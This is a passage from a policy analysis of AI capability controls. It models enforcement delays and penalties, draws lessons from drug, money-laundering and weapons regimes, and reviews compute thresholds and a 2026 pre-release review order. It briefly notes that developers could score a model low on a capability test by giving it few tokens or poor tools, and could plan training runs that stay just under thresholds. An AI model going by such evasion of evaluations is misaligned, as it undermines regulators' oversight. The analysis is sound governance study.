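The delay doesn't depend on how much an actor values the capability, so the control delays everyone who doesn't yet have it by the same amount. If the cost falls threefold a year, g is ln 3, or about 1.10. Doubling the cost then delays them by 0.69/1.10 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. Another doubling adds another 7.6 months, and a tenfold increase delays them by about 25 months. Faster progress shortens these delays. If the cost fell 15-fold a year, as one pair of AISI's hacking prices would imply, doubling it would delay them by only three months.

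Penalties work differently. Suppose an authority catches one offender in ten, and getting caught costs the offender the equivalent of $500,000. The expected penalty is $50,000, which an offender adds to the price of the capability. If the penalty doesn't change, the total never falls below $50,000, even if the capability itself is free, so anyone who values the capability at less than that will never find it worthwhile. But the penalty delays an actor who values it at a higher amount, v, by only ln(v/(v − 50,000))/g, where g is the exponential rate at which the price falls. This delay is very short when v is large.

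The table applies both controls to a capability that costs $10 million today and gets three times cheaper every year. The buyers and their valuations are invented.

| Buyer | Value to the buyer | Months until worthwhile, no control | With the cost doubled | With an expected penalty of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency of a hostile state | $5 million | 7.6 | 15.1 | 7.7 |
| Criminal gang | $500,000 | 32.7 | 40.3 | 33.9 |
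| Lone fraudster | $40,000 | 60.3 | 67.9 | Never |

The penalty keeps the fraudster out for good, delays the gang by five weeks and delays the state agency by about three days. Even three days is an overestimate, since few governments could make a foreign agency pay. Doubling the cost delays all three but excludes none of them. The government also has to do it early, because by month 20 the state agency already has the capability.

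These delays apply only if the control covers the cheapest way of getting the capability. If a rule doubles the cost of training a model but someone else releases the weights of an equally able one six months later, the offender can wait and download it. The offender then pays mainly to run the model, and doubling a bill of a few hundred dollars will deter hardly anyone. An expected penalty would still have some deterrent effect, provided the authority could catch people.

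### When enforcement outgrows its budget

Catching people gets harder as their number grows. If an authority can investigate 100 users a year and there are 200, each faces a 50% chance of being investigated. With 2,000 users the chance is 5%, and the expected penalty is a tenth of what it was, even though the law hasn't changed. To keep the expected penalty constant, the authority would have to expand as fast as the number of users.

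Sytsma's framework compares the number of actors who want a capability with the access that the regime is prepared to tolerate. The authority has to keep out the rest, and the model tracks whether that burden eventually exceeds what the regime can sustain. Most people who want access are not criminals. Koonin points out that restraint on AI requires doctors, farmers and software developers to give up something useful, which was never true of restraint on nuclear weapons. A regime can therefore tolerate too little access as well as too much.

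Suppose 40 actors find a capability worth its cost today, the regime tolerates 20 of them, and the authority can keep out up to 100 others. If the number who want it doubles every year, the authority must keep out 60 after one year and 140 after two, so it reaches its limit after about 19 months. Doubling the cost of the capability, at the rate of decline used above, would postpone the limit to about 27 months. Halving the authority's cost per person kept out would let it handle 200 and postpone the limit to about 30 months. Doing both would postpone it to about 37 months. These numbers are invented too, but they show why Sytsma recommends enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. For example, an authority that inspects five suppliers carries out five inspections however many customers those suppliers have.

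According to Sytsma, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. One possible reconstruction from the parts of the model, not Sytsma's own list, is that the cost of the capability must keep falling, demand must grow well beyond tolerated access, and the cost of keeping out the excess must grow beyond the budget. A government can do little about the first for long. It can influence the second by raising the cost of access or admitting more legitimate users, and the third by choosing cheaper methods of enforcement. Sytsma expects these measures to delay failure, though perhaps not to contain the capability permanently, and would use the extra time to work on safeguards for downstream inputs.

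### Why half-funded monitoring can create work without reducing harm

Sytsma's actors decide only whether to acquire a capability. Economists use inspection games to study what happens next, when an authority looks for violations and the other side adapts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the condition that a firm complies if complying costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught. In its audit example, an auditor checks 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and notices a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%, in one year and about 69% over three years.

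Those chances add up only if the fault stays the same. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) study a firm that can change its conduct after each penalty. The regulator first commits to a detection technology. The firm then decides whether to do something harmful and, if the regulator catches and penalises it, whether to pay for a redesign. The redesigned version is still a violation, but the regulator has to detect it all over again. Penalties are capped, so the regulator can't simply threaten to ruin the firm.

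The game has three equilibria, meaning stable patterns in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. In full compliance, the firm never starts the harmful practice. In "harm until recognition", it starts and then stops when the regulator catches it. In "persistent redesign", it returns with a new version each time it is caught.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the speed of detection separates them. Suppose a harmful practice earns a firm $10 million a month, the fine is $20 million, and a redesign costs $30 million and takes no time.

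- If the regulator needs less than two months on average to recognise the practice, the firm would earn less than the fine, so it complies.
- If recognition takes between two and five months, the first version makes a profit. A second would not earn back the $50 million for the redesign and the next fine, so the firm stops when caught.
- If recognition takes more than five months, every new version makes a profit and the firm never stops.

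If the regulator spends heavily on monitoring and reduces the time from twelve months to six, it handles two cases a year instead of one. The public still suffers just as much harm, because the firm is always running some version of the practice. Reducing the time further, to four months, ends the practice after the first case. Jin and colleagues find the same kind of threshold in their full model. More monitoring can increase the workload without reducing total harm until it passes the threshold and the firm's behaviour changes.

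The threshold rises when AI makes redesigns cheaper for the firm. In the example, if a redesign cost $10 million instead of $30 million, the regulator would have to recognise each version within three months instead of five. A regulator whose budget hadn't changed since last year could fall below the threshold even if it made no mistakes.

The model describes a firm that the regulator can identify and fine. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* extends the idea to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where the offender is often out of reach. Against offenders it cannot punish, an authority has to rely on speed instead of fines. If the fine in the example were zero, no offender would comply fully, because a first attempt would cost nothing. The authority could still make offenders give up after that attempt, but only if it recognised each new version within three months,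 before the offender could earn back the $30 million spent on the redesign.

Speed also depends on the people who check the alerts. Jin and colleagues conclude that when humans must review an AI system's alerts and there are too few reviewers, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the intensity of detection. For example, a provider might have a million users, 100 of them offenders, and staff who can review 200 alerts a month. A system that flags 90% of offenders and 1% of everyone else would produce about 10,090 alerts. If the staff picked 200 at random, they would find about two offenders. Flagging 99% of offenders would hardly change that. If the system instead flagged only one innocent user in 10,000, it would produce about 190 alerts, and the staff could review them all and find 90 offenders.

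A good regulator can also lose its funding because it has no violations left to catch. *Both eyes open* (2023) models AI companies and regulators who respond to financial incentives, and finds that a bounty for catching unsafe companies doesn't work. Companies act safely while a competent regulator is active, so it earns no bounties. It then saves money by becoming less competent, and the companies go back to neglecting safety. Payments work better if they rise with the regulator's ability to detect violations or with the number of safe companies. A legislature that judges a monitoring agency by its prosecutions could create the same incentive for the agency to become less competent.

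### Joining, cheating or staying out

A firm may also be able to avoid the regime altogether. Koonin notes that bank supervision works because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or release its models openly. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a draft posted to the forum LessWrong, gives a developer three options: join the regime and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay out. The draft has little authority, but its set-up is useful and its arithmetic is easy to check.

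Honest membership has to be better than both alternatives. To be better than cheating, it requires

(chance of a sanction for cheats − chance of a sanction for honest members) × fine > net gain from cheating

The honest members' chance is there because authorities make mistakes. To be better than staying out, it requires

value of membership − cost of compliance > chance of a sanction for honest members × fine

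The fine has to be high enough to deter cheats but low enough that honest firms will still join despite the risk of a wrongful fine. Suppose membership is worth $50 million to a developer, compliance costs $20 million, and cheating gains it $50 million more than complying, before any fines. If the authority fines 50% of cheats and 5% of honest members, any fine between about $111 million and $600 million will work. If it catches only 10% of cheats, no fine will work, because deterring them would take more than $1 billion and honest developers would stay out above $600 million. Cutting wrongful fines from 5% to 1% of honest members would fix this without better detection, since any fine between about $556 million and $3 billion would then work.

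The value of membership depends on what outsiders are denied. A government can raise it by letting only members buy large numbers of chips, rent big clusters or sell to public bodies, which again requires placing duties on suppliers. The draft also assumes that membership becomes more valuable as the regime covers more of the industry. If so, a regime with few members might fail to attract more, even if everyone would prefer a large one.

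A criminal gang gains nothing from membership, so it would stay out. A hostile state might join to get access to chips, or because it also fears the criminals, and then cheat if the authority is unlikely to find out. Larger fines would not help much, because a government can refuse to pay them. The main deterrent is the threat of losing whatever it joined to get.

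## Learning from controls on drugs, money and weapons

Governments have spent decades trying to keep drug ingredients, criminal money and weapons away from people who ignore the law. The examples above used invented numbers, but this record is real evidence of how controls affect determined offenders. How much of it applies to AI depends on whether the controlled thing is scarce, can be copied and gets cheaper over time, and whether violations leave traces.

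### Drug precursors

A precursor is a chemical that becomes part of the finished drug. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the main precursors of methamphetamine, are also ingredients of cold medicines, so governments usually restrict their sale instead of banning them. Making these chemicals takes a large industrial plant, so there are few producers.

A 1988 US law required companies that traded these chemicals in bulk to keep records, report transactions and give notice of imports and exports. Pharmaceutical companies lobbied for an exemption for tablets and capsules, and Congress granted it. According to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*, officers found exempt tablets at an illegal laboratory within a month of the law's enactment. Congress didn't end the exemption for ephedrine tablets until 1993, and even then it left pseudoephedrine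 tablets exempt.

Diversion on this scale left written records. Those that investigators seized from one manufacturer showed that it had bought about 191 metric tons of the two chemicals between January 1994 and May 1995. Most of that went to methamphetamine traffickers. From May to December 1995, the DEA seized more than 25 metric tons from three companies.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what the 1995 action did to the market and how long the effects lasted.

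| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

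The researchers found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Marginal Revolution's *The War on Drugs* (2009), a blog post about the study, quotes their conclusion that the DEA's action may have been its greatest success of this kind. They attribute that success to the small number of suppliers, and doubt that the same approach would work as well against cocaine or heroin.

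If hospital admissions climbed back at a steady rate over the 18 months, the raids prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. The true number may be higher, because methamphetamine use had been rising before the raids. The benefit was worthwhile, but modest for the best result in the agency's history.

The raids may not have caused all of the fall in Californian hospital admissions. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray review 26 studies of 37 interventions in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* They list the 1995 company closures and the 1993 law, which they date to 1995, as separate successes. One study links the law to a 48% fall in admissions, and Dobkin and Nicosia link the closures to a 50% fall, but these are probably largely the same fall.

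Of the 37 interventions, 14 were effective. Both closures of rogue companies worked, as did five of the ten wholesale controls, but only seven of the 25 retail controls. The count gives large and small effects equal weight, so it is only a rough guide. Still, it supports the case for concentrating enforcement on a few large suppliers. Interventions commonly failed because the rule covered a chemical that producers weren't using, the rule affected only small producers, or suppliers found another source or route.

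Some controls had lasting effects. In 2006 the United States restricted a chemical used in making cocaine, a direct substitute for one it already controlled. The price of cocaine doubled, and the share of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. Studies that followed the market for five to eight years found little or no recovery. Producers may have run out of convenient alternatives, although the review does not establish this.

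The retail controls show why evasion matters. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states limited purchases of cold medicines, and most of them made buyers show identification. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that these laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. Having fewer laboratories was useful in itself because they produce toxic waste. But the study found no change in consumption and no rise in price, probably because imports from Mexico replaced the lost production.

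A study in Giommoni and colleagues' review estimates that precursor controls raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%, but that the switch to Mexican imports removed 62% to 83% of the effect on the drug's price. Free open-weight models could weaken controls on AI training in the same way, by giving people an alternative to training their own.

Controls can also change who breaks the rules. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, studied Czech rules on methamphetamine precursors, introduced in a market of small producers. They found that organised crime had become more involved, which the rules might have encouraged, and that public health had not clearly improved.

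Authorities now monitor the legal trade in precursors closely. UN News (2026) reports that more than 190 countries and territories used a shared system to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments in 2025. Offenders have moved to other chemicals. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) received reports of 147 chemicals in more than 500 incidents in its 2024 reporting period, and fewer than 15% of them were under international control. Methamphetamine is no weaker than it was before the 1995 raids. *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine* (Caulkins, 2025) cites an average purity of 91.3% for methamphetamine from street-level dealers.

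### Money laundering

Rules against money laundering require banks to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities, in order to detect customers who are hiding the proceeds of crime. The Financial Action Task Force sets the international standards, and reviewers check each country's compliance about once a decade, according to RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*.

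Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that anti-money laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind that estimate. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of the roughly $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol asks whether the real target of the rules is legitimate business.

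A bank can have all the required procedures and still miss enormous flows of suspicious money. Between 2007 and 2015, the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, handled about €200 billion for customers from outside Estonia, and much of it was suspicious. An employee, Howard Wilkinson, warned managers in 2013, but the public learned the full scale only in 2018. In 2022, the bank agreed to pay about $2 billion to settle American and Danish cases. Because national supervisors had missed too much, the European Union has since set up a central authority, which plans to supervise the riskiest financial firms directly from 2028.

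However, the share of money seized is a poor measure of how well these rules work. It leaves out crimes that people never attempted because they could not safely use the proceeds, convictions that rested on bank records, and the fees that criminals pay others to hide their money.

Those benefits could be large enough to justify the cost. On the crude assumption that each dollar of criminal proceeds does a dollar of harm, the checks would pay for themselves if criminals would make 10% more without them. No one has shown that they would, and the $3 trillion figure is also a rough estimate. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, accept that effectiveness is hard to measure but judge the system complicated, expensive and seemingly far from effective. Their verdict is fairer than one based on Pol's percentage alone.

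AI regulators could avoid some of this uncertainty by planning how to evaluate their rules before introducing them. Dobkin and colleagues could measure the effects of the cold-medicine laws because states introduced them at different times, so states with and without a law could be compared in the same month. Regulators could make a similar comparison if they required customer checks at some AI providers a few months before others. They would also have to record how many refused customers got access elsewhere, or they would wrongly count those customers as stopped.

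### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors traditionally compared a state's records of its nuclear material with what they found at the sites it had declared.

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and passed IAEA inspections throughout the 1980s. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme that was about a decade old. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site IAEA inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they had no routine right to enter. The programme was too big to hide from inspectors who could go anywhere they chose. In June 1991 they photographed trucks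 carrying away enrichment equipment, and in September they found documents describing the weapons work.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States that adopt it must declare much more, from uranium mines to factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and collect dust to test for particles of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. But it is voluntary, and a government with something to hide can refuse it or stop cooperating. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself in 2003, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

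Private suppliers exposed another weakness in weapons controls. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies in several countries. In October 2003 American and British intelligence tracked a Libya-bound shipment of centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory, and the authorities intercepted it in Italy. Libya gave up its programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. That April, the UN Security Council required every country to control exports of weapons-related goods and outlaw helping non-state groups get such weapons.

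Shutting down the network did not recover everything it had spread. Investigators found digital copies of warhead designs on its members' computers in Switzerland, and no one can be sure they found every copy. More encouragingly, Libya had bought a warhead design and many centrifuge parts but was still years from a bomb because it lacked the skill and industry to use them.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections don't fully explain this. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked because the great powers made it a pillar of their foreign policy. The great powers protected states that complied and threatened states that did not. They also had reasons to overlook violations by their allies,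 a weakness that any AI agreement among allies would share.

### Chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks killed more than 20 people and injured thousands. The group had money, land, trained chemists and companies it could use to buy supplies, so it was much better equipped than most terrorists.

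Aum Shinrikyo had planned something far worse than its sarin attack in Tokyo, but the difficulty of producing and delivering the weapons saved more lives than inspectors did. The plant it built to make sarin by the tonne never worked as intended. The sarin used in Tokyo was impure, and the attackers released it crudely. The group's attempts at biological weapons apparently harmed nobody.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons and sends inspectors to military and industrial sites, came into force in 1997, two years after Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. The attack is therefore little evidence of how well the convention's inspections work. They might not have helped anyway, since they rely mainly on what governments declare, and the Japanese government didn't know about the group's sarin plant. The police had a better chance, because in late 1994 they found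 residues of sarin production in soil near the group's compound, but they did not raid it until two days after the attack in March 1995. Japan passed a law against making or possessing sarin the following month and ratified the convention that September.

The comparison with AI is closest when a model supplies knowledge but someone still has to make the product. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe researchers at a small American drug company who used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted would be more toxic. A group would still have to produce the chemical, and Aum's chemists already knew what they wanted to make. A model that could help a group fix a failing production process would remove more of the protection that Japan had in 1995 than a list of molecules would. Safety tests should therefore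 measure practical help with production as well as knowledge of chemistry.

### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

None of these regimes resembles AI as a whole, but each resembles part of it. The table uses broad judgements to apply the four tests to the older regimes and to three things that an AI regime might control.

| Controlled thing | Is it scarce? | Can people copy it? | Does its cost fall? | Do violations leave traces? |
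|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug precursors | At the factory, but not in shops | No, but substitutes exist | Slowly | Shipments and sales records |
| Criminal money | No | No, but it moves electronically | Moving it has become cheaper | Bank records |
| Nuclear material and equipment | Yes | Only the designs | Slowly | Buildings, purchases and particles |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | Only the instructions | Slowly | Purchases and residues |
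| Large clusters of AI chips | Yes | No | Quickly, for a fixed ability | Buildings, purchases and power use |
| Access to hosted models | The provider can limit it | No, though distillation can copy some abilities | Quickly | Account and usage records |
| Downloaded models | No | Yes, exactly | Quickly | Few until someone uses them |

Large computing clusters are the closest AI equivalent of nuclear equipment and of the suppliers that the DEA raided in 1995. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the spread of AI will probably be harder to monitor than the spread of nuclear technology, except perhaps for chips. Even for chips, counting legal sales is not enough, because some are smuggled.

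Checks on users of hosted models are more like banking rules, in that most of the people they cover are innocent. Judging by Pol's figures, such checks could be expensive.

A downloaded model is most like the warhead files in Switzerland, because no one can recall every copy. How dangerous that is depends on the crime. Libya's warhead design was of little use without the industry to build the weapon, and a model's advice about sarin is of little use without the means to make it, but a model can attack computer systems without a factory. Comparisons with older weapons controls therefore overstate the prospects for controlling models used for hacking.

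The biggest difference between drugs and AI is that the cost of a given AI capability would keep falling even if everyone obeyed the controls on chips. After the DEA raided suppliers, the price of methamphetamine fell back in 1995 because producers found new supplies, and a better-designed control might have stopped them. An equally successful raid on chip suppliers would still restrict access to a given AI capability only temporarily, because the capability would keep getting cheaper.

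The older regimes were also slow. Iraq's programme ran for about ten years before inspectors found it, and the Danske flows lasted eight years. In the precursor case, officers found the loophole within a month, but Congress took about five years to close even part of it. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed models' hacking ability. If an AI regime needed a new law for each loophole, the ability it was trying to regulate would usually have spread before the law passed.

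Emery-Xu and colleagues consider detection fast enough if a regime can discover and disrupt a violation before the violator gains a decisive advantage. If a secret training run takes four months and governments need two months to agree on a response, inspectors would have to discover the run within its first two months. Annual inspections would be nearly useless for this, and large clusters would probably need continuous monitoring.

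### When nonproliferation works

A nonproliferation regime is meant to limit how many actors have a technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose one for AI, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A small group of states would have the most powerful systems and agree on norms for using them, and other states would get economic benefits in return for forgoing those systems. They think the regime's value depends on three questions, which they believed no one could answer in 2024.

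One factor is whether people can enjoy a technology's benefits without having the technology itself. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer countries nuclear power without nuclear weapons. Hosted models could play a similar role for AI, because a hospital can use one without possessing its weights. But if advanced AI ran on the same chips that the rest of the economy needs, restricting those chips would do more economic damage than most countries would accept.

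Another question is whether AI will lead to weapons that can cause mass destruction and can't be effectively defended against. If so, and especially if small groups could use them, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider nonproliferation a necessary part of any regime. The Czech precursor study suggests caution about half-measures. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that a state with restricted access to computing may cut corners on safety to keep up.

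Nonproliferation is more likely to keep AI development stable if the incentive to take dangerous risks fades as AI improves. That incentive faded with nuclear weapons once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack. Another warhead then added little, so they could agree to limit their arsenals. If developers learn to build advanced systems that reliably do what their makers intend, they may likewise see little reason to risk a more dangerous design for a small gain, and nonproliferation could be enough. But if every advance continues to reward whoever takes the greatest risk, limiting the number of developers only postpones an accident.

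AI shows no clear sign of such a plateau so far, since the leading models are still improving quickly and their developers are still competing. But the argument mainly concerns a frontier target. For a fixed-capability target, nonproliferation can succeed without a plateau if it delays access until defences are ready.

History gives less reason to expect the leading powers to restrain themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers giving up developing an important military technology for which they had no substitute. The leading members of the Biological Weapons Convention already had nuclear weapons, which they thought more useful than the biological weapons they agreed to give up. The convention had no system of verification, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The United States and China may therefore find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous AI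 from terrorists than on limiting their own.

Even a successful nonproliferation regime needs constant maintenance. Excluded states resent what they lose, and companies in the leading states want to sell to them. During the Cold War, Western countries ran a strict system of export controls called CoCom, but they replaced it with a weaker arrangement once the Soviet threat had gone. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that nonproliferation may take more effort as the danger appears to shrink.

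## Choosing which models trigger review and keeping the test current

Much of the upkeep in an AI regime goes into defining a "covered model", meaning one that meets the regime's test for extra duties or review. That test can go out of date while the law around it stays the same. Lawmakers have used three kinds of test, based on the compute used to train the model, the size of its developer, and the model's measured capabilities.

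### The thresholds lawmakers have chosen

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. But a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as test results or the number of business users.

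California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law. The amended act uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

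In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would add tiers based on spending. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July text measures revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months and counts a developer's affiliates. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 uses a test of hacking ability instead of compute or size.

| Regime | Status | Compute | Developer's size | Measured ability |
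|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Not required | Can bring in smaller models |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Not used |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Not used |
| FRONTIER bill, July text | Proposed | 10^26 | "Large": revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Not used |
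| Order of 2 June | In force, voluntary | Not used | Not used | Classified test of hacking ability |

### What each test catches and misses

Compute is the easiest of the three to check early. A common approximation for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

so a developer can work out the total before the run starts. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it over the European line and far below the Californian one. An authority can check the figure against the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each doing a useful 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, need about 29 days to reach 10^25, and a cloud provider's records would show whether a customer had used that much.

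Compute is a poor guide to some kinds of danger. AlphaFold, at about 10^20 FLOP, reaches none of these thresholds. President Biden's October 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, tried to address this by setting a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but AlphaFold used only about a thousandth of that. A firm can also avoid a threshold by planning a run that stops just short of it, or by leaving some stages of training out of the count. To try to prevent such omissions, the EU counts compute used to generate artificial training data, and the FRONTIER bill counts substantial later modifications.

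An authority can check a developer's size from audited accounts. A size test spares universities and small companies a lot of paperwork, and it suits a frontier target because the leading developers spend heavily. But a developer's size is weak evidence of what its model can do. FRONTIER's upper tiers cover only developers with both enough revenue and enough spending, so a research company that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money but sold nothing would fall outside them. It would still have the basic duties that apply to anyone who trains above 10^26, such as publishing a transparency report. Size tests also become less useful over time for fixed-capability targets, because the access effect lets ever smaller firms reach the same capability.

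Measured ability is closest to what the public cares about. A test of ability also doesn't become easier to evade as algorithms improve, since a cheaper model that can do the same things gets the same score. But somebody has to design the test, obtain the model and run the test properly, and the results come only after training, when a thief could already have taken the weights. The test also covers only what its designers thought of. The June order's test, for example, would miss a model that could help with a pathogen but not with hacking.

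*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* compares the thresholds that companies set for themselves. Meta's framework calls for safeguards only if a model has every ability that a given threat scenario needs, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may act on partial signs. Two similar models could therefore be treated differently because different companies built them. A government threshold would remove that inconsistency, but developers would still have an incentive to score just below it. A developer that gave its model few tokens or poor tools during the test would get a lower score than its users would later get from the same model.

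A sensible regime would use both compute and ability, as the EU partly does. Compute is easy to check, so it would determine which developers must submit to testing, and their duties would then depend on the results. The regime would also need a way to test models below the compute threshold, for example when a researcher reports one or the authority calls one in.

### Why compute thresholds weaken

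Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, use the term governance misspecification for a rule whose proxy no longer tracks its purpose. An older example is a 1992 American copyright law that required makers of digital audio recorders to limit copying and pay royalties. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that an early MP3 player didn't meet the law's definition of a recorder, because it copied music from computers, which the law didn't cover. The law stayed in force while people copied music on machines outside its scope.

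A compute threshold is a proxy for dangerous ability, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. In image recognition, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by roughly 60% a year, according to figures collected by Pilz and colleagues. If that rate held for language models, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when Biden's order set that threshold, would need about 6 × 10^24 now, which is below even the European threshold. The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds would amount to about two and a half years of progress.

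Developers can also make a model more capable without increasing its training compute. In the Lyptus study, a bigger token budget more than tripled the length of hacking task that one OpenAI model could handle.

When a small model is distilled from a large one, its compute count leaves out the computing used to train the large model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That would cover a large company making a cheaper version of its own product, but not a project on the scale of the 1,000-example experiments.

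Tools built around a model have a similar effect. Measuring training compute would not have shown how much the hacking software contributed to the attacks of autumn 2026.

Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, the same threshold catches more and more developers who are far from the frontier. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million today and hardware costs keep falling by 29% a year, it will cost about $25 million in four years. A single threshold can't serve every purpose for long, because an authority tracking the leaders would want to raise it to avoid being swamped, while one worried about a fixed ability would want to lower it.

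The July text of FRONTIER defines catastrophic risk in fixed terms, as a material contribution to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it authorises the responsible official to raise the compute and size thresholds, not to lower them. Raising them helps an overworked regulator, but tracking a fixed level of capability requires lowering them.

The bill's definition may also weaken over time, even if nobody amends it. For weapons, it counts only assistance "not otherwise publicly available". Once an open-weight model offers the same help, a developer could argue that its own model no longer adds any risk. The argument has some logic, since blocking a second source achieves less than blocking the first. But accepting it would gradually release all developers from the duty to guard against an ability as that ability spread.

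### Review before release as it works now

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) sets up a review that developers can join voluntarily. Agencies maintain a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. A developer can ask whether its unfinished model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose some of those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare. A client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for designing the scheme.

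The length of the review window was contested. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. A long review harms security as well as profits, because the 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, so a hospital's security team has to wait too.

The order expressly rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points to the institutional structure behind it. It soon became hard to see how the arrangement was voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes OpenAI's statement that it was starting GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July,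 Axios reported that the administration had given the green light for a broad launch. The think tank treats this as government approval in practice.

All of that, including OpenAI's wait for permission, happened before the agencies were due to finish the scheme's rules. In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Secrecy has an advantage, since developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on questions they have never seen. But it also means that a company that disagrees with the NSA director has little information with which to argue its case.

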